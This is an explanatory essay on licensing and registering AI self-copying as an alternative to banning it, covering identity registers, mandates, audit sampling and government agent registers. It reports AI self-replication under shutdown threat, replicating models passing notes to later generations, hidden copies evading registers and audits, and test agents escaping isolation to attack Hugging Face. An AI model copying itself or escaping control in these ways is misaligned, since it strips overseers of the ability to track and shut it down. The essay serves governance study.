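# Licensed and registered AI copying as an alternative to banning it

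## What would a ban on AI copying forbid, and what would a licence allow?

Licensed AI copying would allow new copies of an AI system if a person or company registers each copy, auditors can inspect it, and the number of copies stays under a limit. A ban is the better-known option. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and advocacy groups have proposed several bans on AI systems that copy themselves, mainly out of concern that people could lose the ability to switch off a system that multiplies without their help. Hardly anyone has worked out the licensed alternative, so arguments about it draw on fields where a controlled legal supply grew up beside an illegal one, such as methadone treatment for opioid dependence, licensed cannabis shops, and legal music and film streaming.

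### Weights, copies and agents

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and each running system is a copy, or instance. Many copies can run from the same weights at once. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. Open-weight models handled about a third of the text that went through it in late 2025, according to OpenRouter data cited in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

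"Copying" an AI can mean duplicating its weights onto another machine or starting another copy from weights that stay where they are. Once the weights are on another machine, the original owner may have no way to stop their use, so the theft of a company's secret weights would be a serious incident. Companies routinely start more copies on their own servers, and they can stop all of those copies by shutting the servers down.

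AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one, now start some of these routine copies themselves. An agent can split a large task among sub-agents, which are further copies that work under its direction and often run from the same weights. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that "delegate hours of work to other agents". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. That figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms, those run by its paying customers, and those at other companies.

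Most of the argument over bans is about who starts the copying. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which people set nine Claude agents to work in parallel on one problem in AI safety research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents worked for a little over 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of computing, and recovered 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of it in a week. Because people decided to run nine agents, this was copying that a person orders. Self-started copying is copying that an AI system begins itself. The extreme case is what Liu and colleagues call self-replication, in which a model puts a complete working replica of itself onto other machines with no human supervision.

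Sub-agents are an in-between case. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to finish a job by morning, and the agent starts forty sub-agents to do it. The engineer ordered the result, but the agent chose to make the copies and chose how many. On a literal reading this is self-started copying too, though most people who want a ban have something very different in mind.

### The wording of the proposed bans

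The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which later proposals refer back to, says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so that a system could not get round it by building a slightly altered successor.

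Two details of that sentence matter for a licence. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so on a strict reading, a system that copied itself unaided would breach it even with a person's approval. It also prohibits an ability, whereas a criminal law would normally prohibit an act, so a developer could breach it by building a system that could copy itself, even if the system never did so.

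The same scientists asked governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Such a register would list models but would not show whether ten copies of a model were running or 30,000. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes an earlier statement by scientists from China and the West, which recommends that crossing a red line should lead to the immediate termination of a system, "including all copies". Nobody can carry out such an order without knowing where the copies are, which is a reason to register them whatever one thinks about licensing.

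The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. It is often counted among the proposals to ban self-replication, but the call itself names no red lines. The accompanying questions and answers give several examples, including a prohibition on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers add that they endorse no specific line. On the campaign's website, they define red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The self-replication example fits that definition badly, because it allows replication that a human has explicitly authorised. The organisers also expect national regulators to license and audit advanced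 AI systems.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on advanced AI, comes closest to joining a ban to a licence. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* lists "unauthorised replication" among the capabilities that a national regulator should prohibit, and sets three licences beside the prohibition:

- a training licence for models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train;
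- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above a certain speed, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are;
- an application licence for products built on a licensed model, with automatic approval where the product adds no significant capability.

None of the three covers how many copies a licensee may run. The brief also doesn't explain what would make replication authorised, and its detailed prohibitions no longer include replication. The omission is a pity, because ControlAI does address authorisation in the neighbouring rule on AI systems escaping their designated environments. That rule would let the regulator forbid access beyond those environments "even with authorisation" if it judged the scope unsafe, but ControlAI wrote no such clause for copying.

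A ban with no stated exception appears in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of the Forum's expert council on AI. Its entry on replication reads "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The article explains that rules of this type bind a system even when the forbidden behaviour would serve a human request, and it stresses that listing a line does not mean advocating it. Elsewhere it refers to "unauthorized" self-replication, so the entry may omit an exception partly for brevity.

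Most of these texts forbid copying that lacks human permission, which presupposes that somebody grants permission and that somebody should be able to check afterwards that it was granted. The proposals leave out the details, most importantly whose permission counts. A fraudster who tells his agent to spread across as many machines as it can reach has given explicit human authorisation. Read literally, the Beijing wording and the example from the Global Call would both permit this copying and leave him to be dealt with under the laws on fraud and hacking. A licence would be stricter, because it names the authority whose approval makes a copy legal.

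Volume is a further difficulty. In the forum discussion beneath the Global Call, one commenter asked whether a human who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions would slow anything down. The commenter was discussing self-improvement, but the same worry applies to copying. If, for illustration, each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform ran for a day and a person needed thirty seconds to approve each new one, approvals would take 250 hours of work a day, or about thirty people working full-time. Shorter-lived agents would require far more. Anthropic already relies on automation for most of its oversight. Mint reports that software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that a separate system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. At this scale people can only approve copying in bulk, by kind and quantity, and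 bulk approval with conditions is more or less a licence.

Under an outright ban, an agent could not start a copy even with its operator's consent, so a person would have to launch every sub-agent. This would make inspection simpler, because an inspector who found a self-started copy would not need to check whether it had been permitted. The World Economic Forum piece says a red line should be clear and any breach of it obviously unacceptable. An outright ban is clear, but if it covers ordinary sub-agents, some breaches will not be obviously unacceptable. Another commenter on the Global Call made a similar complaint about evolutionary algorithms, an old programming technique in which candidate solutions reproduce inside a program. The reply was that such contained processes are nothing like software that spreads itself over the internet. Both the complaint and the reply are probably right,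 so the definition of a copy would have to distinguish contained processes from software that spreads itself.

None of these texts would forbid the copying that people order. A rule that did so would close down nearly every commercial AI service.

### Three regimes, and the need for a baseline

The choice is between three legal positions.

| | A person starts a copy | An AI system starts a copy with permission | An AI system starts a copy without permission |
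|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Legal, mostly unregistered | Legal, mostly unregistered | Seldom covered by any rule on copying as such |
| Outright ban on self-started copying | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Licensed channel | Legal, with registration if the scheme extends to it | Legal if registered, open to audit and within the copy limit | Illegal |

Licensing is less restrictive than a ban but more restrictive than the current position, so anyone who claims that it would increase or reduce copying needs to say what they are comparing it with. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 self-started copies are running today, that 20 would persist in secret under an outright ban, and that licensing would result in 60 registered copies and 10 illegal ones. Compared with the ban, licensing would halve illegal copies from 20 to 10 but raise the total from 20 to 70. Compared with today, it would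 cut the total from 100 to 70 but raise illegal copies from zero to 10, because no rule currently forbids them. A supporter who says that licensing reduces illegal copying and an opponent who says that it increases the number of AI copies could therefore both be right.

The illegal share, meaning illegal copies as a fraction of all copies, can mislead for the same reason. By definition, it is zero today and would be 100% under an outright ban. In the example, it is one in seven under the licence, or about 14%. Most of the fall from 100% to 14% would happen on the day the law changed, before anyone behaved differently.

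Depending on politics, either baseline could become the relevant one. In September 2026, US lawmakers proposed bans on related activities. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause other advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If laws like these were extended to copying, a licence would relax the rules. The present administration leans against such restrictions. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The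 Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The order may not cover a licence to copy, which would mostly apply after release, but under this administration such a licence would count as a new burden.

### Harm reduction and its precedents

The case for loosening a ban comes from harm reduction, which aims to lessen the damage an activity does instead of ending the activity. It relies mainly on three precedents, each meant to show that a legal supply can draw people away from an illegal one. Methadone programmes offer a supervised alternative to a dangerous illegal drug supply. Licensed cannabis markets compete with illegal sellers, and they also let researchers see whether total use grows. Cheap, convenient streaming services compete with unlawful copying, even though their goods, like AI weights, are files that cost almost nothing to duplicate.

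Heroin, cannabis and the sharing of films and songs without the owner's consent were all already illegal when a legal channel opened. These precedents are therefore directly relevant to replacing a ban on AI copying with a licence. They are much less relevant to introducing a licence today, when most copying is unregistered, because people would have to give up a freedom they now have and the new law would create the illegal market.

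### Who would want an illegal copy?

Firms' reasons for evading a licence are the easiest to understand. A licence costs money, takes time, exposes the holder to auditors, and may cap the number of copies just when more would be most valuable. The nine-agent experiment used $18,000 of computing over about 800 agent-hours, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. An added fee of a few cents an hour would tempt almost nobody to break the law, but a month's wait for approval or a low copy limit might tempt many. These firms resemble people who pirated films because the legal version was expensive or late, and a well-designed licence could probably win most of them over.

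Hobbyists run open-weight models on their own machines out of curiosity, for privacy, or because it is free. Many would not expect to need permission to start a second copy, and some would object on principle to putting their names in a register. They would generally mind the paperwork more than the money. Hobbyists could account for a large part of the illegal copies but only a small part of the harm, which is another reason to be wary of using the share of copies that are illegal as a measure.

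Criminals want copies that can't be traced to them, for fraud or for breaking into computers. Registration would make the copies traceable, so criminals would have no reason to apply honestly for a licence at any price. Some might still apply through a front company and use the licensed copies illegally, a problem known in drug policy as diversion.

AI systems themselves are the unusual group, because nothing like them appears in the three precedents. A system can be said to "want" a copy if it pursues a goal and another copy, especially one beyond its operators' reach, would help it do so. The main worry in the World Economic Forum piece is replication by systems that evade shutdown, and Liu and colleagues built a test of whether a model replicates when it is repeatedly threatened with termination. A system in that position has no legal way to get a copy, because a registered copy needs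 a person or company to answer for it, and the people who could apply on the system's behalf are the ones trying to switch it off.

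## How would registration, audits and a limit on copies work?

A register of copies helps to trace responsibility only if each copy is registered before it does anything consequential. Researchers and lawyers have proposed designs for much of the machinery this needs, but for related problems, such as tracing scams or settling who pays when an AI agent causes harm. As a running example, suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to fill in customs forms, and on a busy day the agent starts a second copy of itself to share the work.

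### Identifying the copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier with two parts. The first part names the system, such as one version of ChatGPT, and every copy of that version shares it. The second part identifies a single copy. The freight company's two copies would therefore have the same first part but different second parts. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies one plane and lets an inspector look up its maintenance and incident history. The paper also proposes attaching a system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of past incidents, and links to the copy's ancestors and descendants to the identifier.

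The family links matter most when AI systems start the copies. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent runs a phone scam by starting many sub-agents, perhaps at several AI companies, to call victims. If the phone company logged every caller's ID, the police could follow the links from any sub-agent back to the first agent and its user. The police could also trace the calls through internet addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time in this case.

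Deciding what counts as one copy is harder. Chan and colleagues treat an instance as roughly a chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. They worked through several awkward cases but did not discuss copy limits, so the right-hand column extends their suggestions to cover such limits.

| Event | Identifier suggested by Chan and colleagues | What it could mean for a copy limit |
|---|---|---|
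| A user opens a new chat | New | One more copy |
| A user reloads a saved session | The old one, so that past incidents stay attached | No new copy, though a dormant one is running again |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues both versions | One for each version, linked to their common ancestor | Two copies where the user may see one conversation |
| A user combines two running systems into a composite | New for the composite, linked to those of its parts | Two copies or three |
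| A customer fine-tunes a system, which means training it further on new data | New system part, linked to the original's | Possibly a fresh licence, since tests of the original may no longer apply |

Counted this way, a copy limit would be unworkable for ordinary chatbots, because each regenerated answer would use up some of the allowance. A practical limit would probably count only AI agents, which would fit the view of Chan and colleagues that IDs are most warranted where AI systems move money or contact people. Counting machines instead of sessions would not help, because one piece of hardware can process requests for several instances together, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out.

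Hosting companies would miss some copies. If a user rents two instances and combines their answers with a program on a laptop, the host sees only two separate sessions. A user can also break a family link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. Hosts could catch this by comparing what a user types into different instances, but Chan and colleagues think measures this invasive may be appropriate only where the stakes are high. People who run open-weight models on their own hardware have no host to issue an ID. The suggestion for them is an automated issuer like Let's Encrypt, which automated security certificates for websites, but nobody has worked out the details.

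An identifier also needs to be linked to a person or company. Chan and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding, in which somebody verifies a person's identity and links it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when a victim has a legal claim, much as internet providers share customers' details in a criminal investigation.

### Permission to copy

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain the most detailed published rules for copying. It describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which every AI agent has a register entry tied to a person or company responsible for it. The public part of the entry doesn't name the responsible party, but the registrar knows who it is and can refuse anyone whose agents have previously lost their registration. The company also writes a mandate, which sets out in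 machine-readable legal terms what the agent may do. Software outside the AI model checks each consequential act against the mandate beforehand and can allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person.

Copying is one of the acts that the software checks, so the company has to make its decisions about copying in advance. In the freight example, the mandate would state:

- whether the agent may copy itself, and for what purpose;
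- how many copies it may make, and how many generations deep the copying may go;
- which models and host machines the copies may use;
- what each copy may do and how much it may spend;
- how long each copy's credential lasts, and whether a person must approve the copy first.

The law would set minimum rules for each class of agent, and companies could set stricter ones. Blycha and colleagues don't propose figures for any of these limits.

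On Monday, the agent's attempt to start a copy triggers the check. If the copy fits the mandate, it is registered under the first agent's entry before it does anything. The copy receives a credential, a signed digital pass derived from its parent's, which can grant the same permissions or fewer but never more. If the first agent may spend $500 a day, its copy could have a limit of $100 or $500 but not $600, and the same rule applies to any copies it makes. The company remains answerable for what the copy did even after the copy has shut down, so it cannot use short-lived copies to avoid liability.

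Inherited limits apply to each copy separately, so forty copies that may each spend $500 a day can spend $20,000 between them. Blycha and colleagues therefore add a second mandate for the whole family of copies, with ceilings on the combined total. This mandate also limits how often the family may refer decisions to a human supervisor, because a growing family could otherwise send more requests than anyone could read. When requests exceed the set rate, the software narrows what the family may do or suspends further copying until the supervisor has caught up. No agent may approve a request from a copy that it made.

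Exact copies are hard for any register to tell apart. The AULA software verifies an agent's identity by checking the agent against a cryptographic record of its identity and state, made at registration. Two exact copies have the same weights and can have the same state, so the register has to distinguish them by a credential, which is a file that somebody can also copy. Blycha and colleagues would keep the credential in special hardware that never releases it. That might work for robots and drones fitted with such a chip, but an agent whose operator moves it to ordinary servers has no equivalent protection.

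*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter system, which the researchers built and tested. Only people can register agents. An outside service confirms to a central registry that a human is opening each user account, and the user then registers each agent. The researchers simulated eight kinds of attack. In one, an agent tried to register copies of itself, and the registry rejected the attempt. An unregistered copy can still run, but it has to use its parent's identity and keys. It can contact only the agents its parent may contact, and each pass it uses expires after a set time or number of requests.

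A pass still gives some protection when hidden copies borrow it, because they share its limit. Ten hidden copies with a pass for 100 requests can make only 100 requests in all. SAGA therefore limits what the copies can do to other registered agents, but it doesn't limit how many copies there are, and the register would show one agent where eleven were running. SAGA also checks for a human only when a user opens an account, so an agent that obtained its user's password might be able to register copies. Syros and colleagues assume that passwords stay secret. As a policy, SAGA is closer to an outright ban on self-started copying, while AULA is closer to a licence.

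In SAGA's tests, the registry needed about 213 milliseconds of computing to register an agent. At 30,000 agents a day, the volume on Anthropic's internal platform, registration would take less than two hours of processing, compared with 250 hours for human approval at thirty seconds each. Automatic checks against rules that people wrote in advance could therefore keep pace with the copying. The difficult part would then be writing good rules, and Blycha and colleagues concede that badly drafted ones could do more harm than they prevent.

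AULA has no comparable results. It is a conceptual design that nobody has shown to work. Simulations are under way at a supercomputing facility, but Blycha and colleagues have reported no findings from them. They describe their statements about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification and an account of the attacks the system should withstand. The protocol by which one company's agent would prove its authority to another's also lacks a detailed technical specification. Nooriam Pty Ltd developed and currently maintains AULA's protocols, so it has an interest in governments adopting the scheme. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over later.

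### How the limits add up

A mandate with low limits can still allow a large family of agents. Suppose each agent may make three copies and copying may go three generations deep. The first agent makes three copies, those make nine, and those make 27, so the family has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 members. A fourth generation would add 81, for a total of 121. Allowing four copies per agent instead of three, with three generations, would give 85. In the family of 40, 27 members are three steps away from the agent that the company set up itself.

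If "three copies" means three at a time, an agent can replace each copy as it finishes, and the family could run through thousands of copies in a week without exceeding 40 at once. If it means three in total, a long-running agent soon uses up its allowance and the company has to apply again. Under either reading, the company can register more first agents. With 25 of them, each at the head of a full family, it would have 1,000 copies. To limit the overall number, a regulator would need to cap it directly, for each company or for the whole register, and watch for companies that split into subsidiaries to get around the cap.

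A limit on the rate of copying limits the total number of copies only if registrations end. If a register accepts 100 new copies a day and each registration lasts seven days with no renewals, the population levels off at 700 after the first week. If half of the copies are renewed for another seven days each time their registration ends, the average registration lasts 14 days and the population settles at 1,400. If nine in ten are renewed, it settles at 7,000. To hold the total at 700, renewals would have to count towards the daily 100.

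The rate limit also gives people more time to notice rapid copying. An agent whose family doubled every hour would have more than 700 members within ten hours. At 100 registrations a day, the family would need a week to get that big, even if no one else were using the register. Blycha and colleagues would add an automatic brake, which narrows what an agent may do when it starts copying in an unusual pattern. But a rate limit is a nuisance for honest companies with sudden peaks in demand. The freight company may need all forty of its copies on the same Monday. A sensible scheme might let companies save up unused registrations, as long as it also capped the number they could use at once.

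### Auditing a sample

A register of thousands of copies is too big to inspect in full, so auditors would take random samples. If 1% of registered copies break the rules, the chance that 300 randomly chosen copies all comply is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Auditing 300 copies would then find at least one rule-breaker about 95% of the time. The size of the register hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. The chance of finding a rule-breaker is higher on a small register. If seven of 700 copies break the rules, 300 audits would find at least one about 98% of the time.

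Rarer violations are much harder to find. If one copy in a thousand breaks the rules, 300 audits have only a 26% chance of finding any, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000. Auditors also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the violations they examine, a 95% chance of catching at least one falls to 78%.

Even a successful random audit leaves most rule-breakers in place. If 300 of 30,000 registered copies break the rules, a random sample of 300 would find about three of them. Random audits are therefore better for estimating how common violations are than for eliminating them. To eliminate them, auditors would have to check the parent, siblings and copies of each rule-breaker they find. This is probably the best reason to record each copy's parent in the register. Sampling the register will never find unregistered copies.

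Many copies would finish their work within minutes, so auditors would mostly examine records rather than running systems. The AULA software logs every decision it makes about an agent's actions. When two companies' agents deal with each other, each side submits a signed record, and the system flags any mismatch. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves gaps. Whoever controls the software that generates a record might forge or suppress it, and two colluding companies could submit false records that agree. Companies may also fully encrypt their dealings, and the system could then compare little more than signatures and would miss patterns that show only in the content.

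An auditor can establish which tools a copy has access to or how often a person reviews its actions, but it is harder to certify that the copy will never violate a safety constraint. Chan and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that certificates should cover only what auditors can feasibly know.

The same paper describes how certifiers can fail. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make. Edelman, whom Chan and colleagues cite, found in 2009 that websites with TRUSTe's certification were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. This is an example of adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply. Copying licences could fail in the same way if companies chose and paid their own auditors. The regulator could guard against this by assigning auditors at random and re-auditing some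 of the copies those auditors approve.

### Switching a copy off

When the customs rush ends and the second copy has finished its forms, the company should close the copy's entry in the register. If the company forgets, the copy's credential still expires on the date set in the mandate.

AULA uses the family links to stop a copy early. The company or a court can cancel the first agent's authority, and some events, such as making an unregistered copy, can trigger cancellation automatically. Cancelling that authority invalidates every credential derived from the first agent's, so one order would cover a family of 40. The system notifies the businesses that deal with these copies, and their own checking software refuses further transactions.

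A copy whose authority has been cancelled may keep running until its host shuts it down, but it can't complete a transaction with any business that checks credentials. Blycha and colleagues propose recording when the authority was legally cancelled and when the copy stopped, so that regulators can measure the gap. A copy made outside the family tree has no derived credential to cancel, so AULA can restrain it only through an admission rule, under which banks, cloud providers and other businesses deal only with registered AI agents.

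News of a cancellation can also arrive late. A business that has lost contact with the system may go on accepting a cancelled credential until it expires, which could be up to a week if credentials last seven days. Under long-standing rules of agency law, the freight company might still be bound by a deal the copy made in the meantime with a partner who didn't know about the cancellation. One-day credentials would shorten that period to a day at most. A group of 700 copies would then need 700 renewals a day, which would take about two and a half minutes of computing at SAGA's registration speed. Short credentials therefore look like an easy precaution, at least where renewal is automatic.

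Abrupt cancellation also causes problems. A copy that stops halfway through a batch of customs forms may leave goods stuck at the border, and cancelling a whole family shuts down copies that did nothing wrong. Blycha and colleagues would instead let companies narrow an agent's permissions and agree notice periods with their partners beforehand. Notice periods make sense for an ordinary breach of contract but would be a mistake for a copy that is breaking into computers, so a licence would need to specify which violations allow notice.

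### Which copies get the places?

A limit on the number of copies does not determine which kinds of copy are registered. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), drawing on *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that natural selection influences which AI systems spread most widely and often favours selfish ones. "Selfish" here describes any trait that expands AI systems' influence at people's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. One example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder for humans to understand.

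Natural selection requires copies that differ, pass on their differences, and multiply at different rates because of them, but the population does not have to grow. Suppose a register has 1,000 places, divided equally between two variants of an agent, and the ratio of one variant's places to the other's rises by 10% with each round of renewals. After 20 rounds, the ratio is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, so the faster-growing variant holds about 87% of the places, although the total is still 1,000. With weekly renewals, this would take less than five months.

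A variant that started with only 1% of the places would be easier to overlook. It would hold about 6% after 20 rounds but 54% after 50. A regulator who tracked only the total number of copies would not detect this growth.

Selection can't act on exact copies, so its effect depends largely on how easily variants arise. Variants can be made deliberately by fine-tuning, but they can also arise when copies pass on what they have learned. Blycha and colleagues cite a study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which each generation of a replicating model left notes for the next. The success rate at setting themselves up on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations. AULA lists an unauthorised learning update as a ground for cancelling an agent's authority, which would remove one source of variation. Notes would be harder to police, because agents need them for ordinary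 work.

The rule for allotting places determines which variants have an advantage. First come, first served would favour the variants that apply fastest, and so those most eager to copy. An auction would favour the variants that earn most for their owners, including any that earn more by cutting corners. If every company had a fixed quota, variants would compete within each company, and managers would presumably give places to the agents they found most useful. A lottery would favour no variant as long as each had the same number of tickets per place it already held, but companies would have a reason to enter their favourites many times. Selection is not harmful in itself. Farmers have used it to breed docile animals, and a regulator who gave places to variants with good audit records would be trying something similar. This would work if the audits were good, but poor audits would favour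 variants that are good at passing them, including by concealment.

Audits can cancel out an advantage gained by breaking the rules, but sampling alone would rarely be enough. A variant that grows 10% faster loses its edge only if auditors remove about 9% of its copies in every round. Auditing 300 copies on a register of 30,000 reaches just 1%. Even if auditors removed every copy of the variant in their sample, its share would still climb from half to about 85% in 20 rounds. When the fault lies in the system rather than in one user's instructions, the regulator would do better to suspend every copy that shares the first part of the identifier. A company could get a new identifier by fine-tuning the system slightly, so the suspension would also have to cover linked versions until somebody has tested them.

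## Who has proposed registering AI agents, and on what terms?

Several governments now plan to register AI agents, AI systems or their developers, but none of the main schemes would license copying. Estonia's government and a US senator have drafted registers for agents, while laws in the European Union and New York cover systems and developers. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, in *Agents, Inc* (2026), proposes a register that companies would join voluntarily in return for legal protection. An official could use any of these registers to find out who answers for an AI system, but not how many copies of it are running. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture is an exception because it sets rules on how many copies an agent may make, but it is not part of any bill.

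| Scheme | What goes on the register | Compulsory? | What the registrant gains | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code | A code for a person's agent | No | Online services can tell the agent from the person | One agent per person at first |
| AI AGENT Act (US bill) | The company or person providing the agent | Only for agents using large platforms' new interfaces | Access to those platforms on a user's terms | None on copies, though platforms may restrict heavy traffic |
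| EU database | High-risk AI systems and their providers | Yes | Permission to sell the system in the EU | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | Yes | Compliance with the law | None |
| Werbach's proposal | The agent | No | Legal protection, such as limited liability | None |

### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes". The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) described a system in which AI would act for people, companies or organisations within defined limits, and others could verify and audit what it did. CPO Magazine compared the ID to a tracking number that would come with a log of each agent's riskier permissions, such as moving money or submitting documents.

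ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that in September Anni Lehari, who leads the state's project on agents, said agents would not receive personal identification codes after all. She said the announcement had been a communications tactic and that the important thing was being able to link an agent to the person it acts for.

An Estonian bill would let people register an additional code for themselves, to use when an agent acts on their behalf. A central database would show which agent was acting for whom. The government first planned to let companies register too and to let one person register several agents, but it has since limited registration to private individuals with one agent each, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code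 for AI* (2026).

This is the only numerical cap in the five schemes, and it limits codes rather than agents. If someone's agent started forty sub-agents to compare phone tariffs, all forty could presumably act under the same code. The cap also seems to reflect caution about a first release more than a judgement about how many agents a person should have. Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, said the government would see how the system worked before deciding what to do next.

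Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, raised the most serious objection. It submitted 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous to adopt as drafted. Estonians prove who they are online with an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, protected by PIN codes. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, argued that registering an agent achieves nothing unless the agent has an equally strong way to identify itself, and that overall security would fall if the agent's method were weaker and people granted it all their authorisations. He also objected that the government had written the law before anyone had designed the technology. The national IT industry association wanted the bill to make clear that the person remains responsible for the agent. None of the ministries had approved the draft by the deadline.

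Vahtras replied that the legal and technical work was proceeding in parallel, and that changing the law first would keep it from delaying the technology later. Registration would be voluntary, and if engineers found they could not give agents their own means of authentication, the law would go unused and harm nobody. This is a fair answer on timing, but it answers only half of the security objection. Ansper also worried that a weak tool might be built, and voluntary registration wouldn't protect people who signed up because they assumed the state had made it safe.

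People also need a reason to get a voluntary code. ERR News mentions an e-resident, a foreigner with access to Estonia's digital services, who already has Anthropic's Claude deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts while he occasionally enters a security code. He would have little reason to register unless the new code saved him that step or services began to require it. The German and Uruguayan cannabis schemes, covered in later sections, both had low take-up even though they offered something people wanted.

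### Senator Warner's register of trusted agents

The American bill offers a more tangible reward. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released it as a discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, on 29 June 2026 and introduced it in the Senate on 21 July under its full name, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*. It was still before the Senate commerce committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it.

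The June draft would require every online platform with more than 50 million US customers to provide an interface through which users' agents could shop, post and change account settings. A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use the interface. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, calls this a registry for trusted AI agents, but it would list providers. According to CyberScoop, the draft would also require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

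People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers, so a hobbyist running an open-weight model on a home computer would have to register to use the interface. Few other provisions in any scheme cover people who have no hosting company to register for them.

Joining could be quick, because the FTC may accept a provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make clear whether agents must wait for the result. If they needn't, a dishonest provider could have nearly six months of access before anyone checked. A certificate would create a presumption of compliance that others could challenge with evidence. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from any one provider, but one with ten clients each paying a tenth would qualify and still depend on fees from the companies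 it assesses, as TRUSTe did.

If an agent breaks its duties to users, for instance by working against their interests or failing to keep records, the FTC could remove its provider from the register. That single decision would cover all of the provider's agents, which is simpler than tracing a family of copies. But the penalty is blunt, and the FTC might hesitate to use it against a company with millions of customers.

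Under the draft bill, platforms could turn unregistered agents away but would not have to. CyberScoop notes that the FTC could not bar platforms from using providers that fail to meet the standards. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not address agents that control a user's browser and visit the platform as if they were the user. As long as that route stays open, registration would give a provider more dependable access, but an agent could reach the platform without it.

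The draft lets a user appoint "1 or more" agents, with no upper limit. Platforms may restrict heavy traffic or charge for it, in proportion to the cost and risk of serving it, so a provider running forty copies might pay the same fee as one running a single busy agent if both sent the same requests.

The provision closest to a rule on copying concerns delegation. An agent may not pass its authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" unless the user has given express, specific and revocable authorisation. If the last four words qualify the whole list, an agent could start copies of itself on its own provider's servers without the user's authorisation. If they qualify only "artificial intelligence system", the user would have to authorise sub-agents, perhaps one by one. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic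 AI Regulation*, summarises the duty more strictly, as a bar on delegating to another agent without express and revocable permission. On that reading, consumers would license some copying themselves, with no official involved. The drafters probably had in mind agents that hand a customer's data to another company, but a court would have to interpret the text as written.

When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an attack by AI agents earlier that month on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were parallel copies of models OpenAI was testing and had escaped a supposedly isolated environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of an investigation by the research organisation METR, more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

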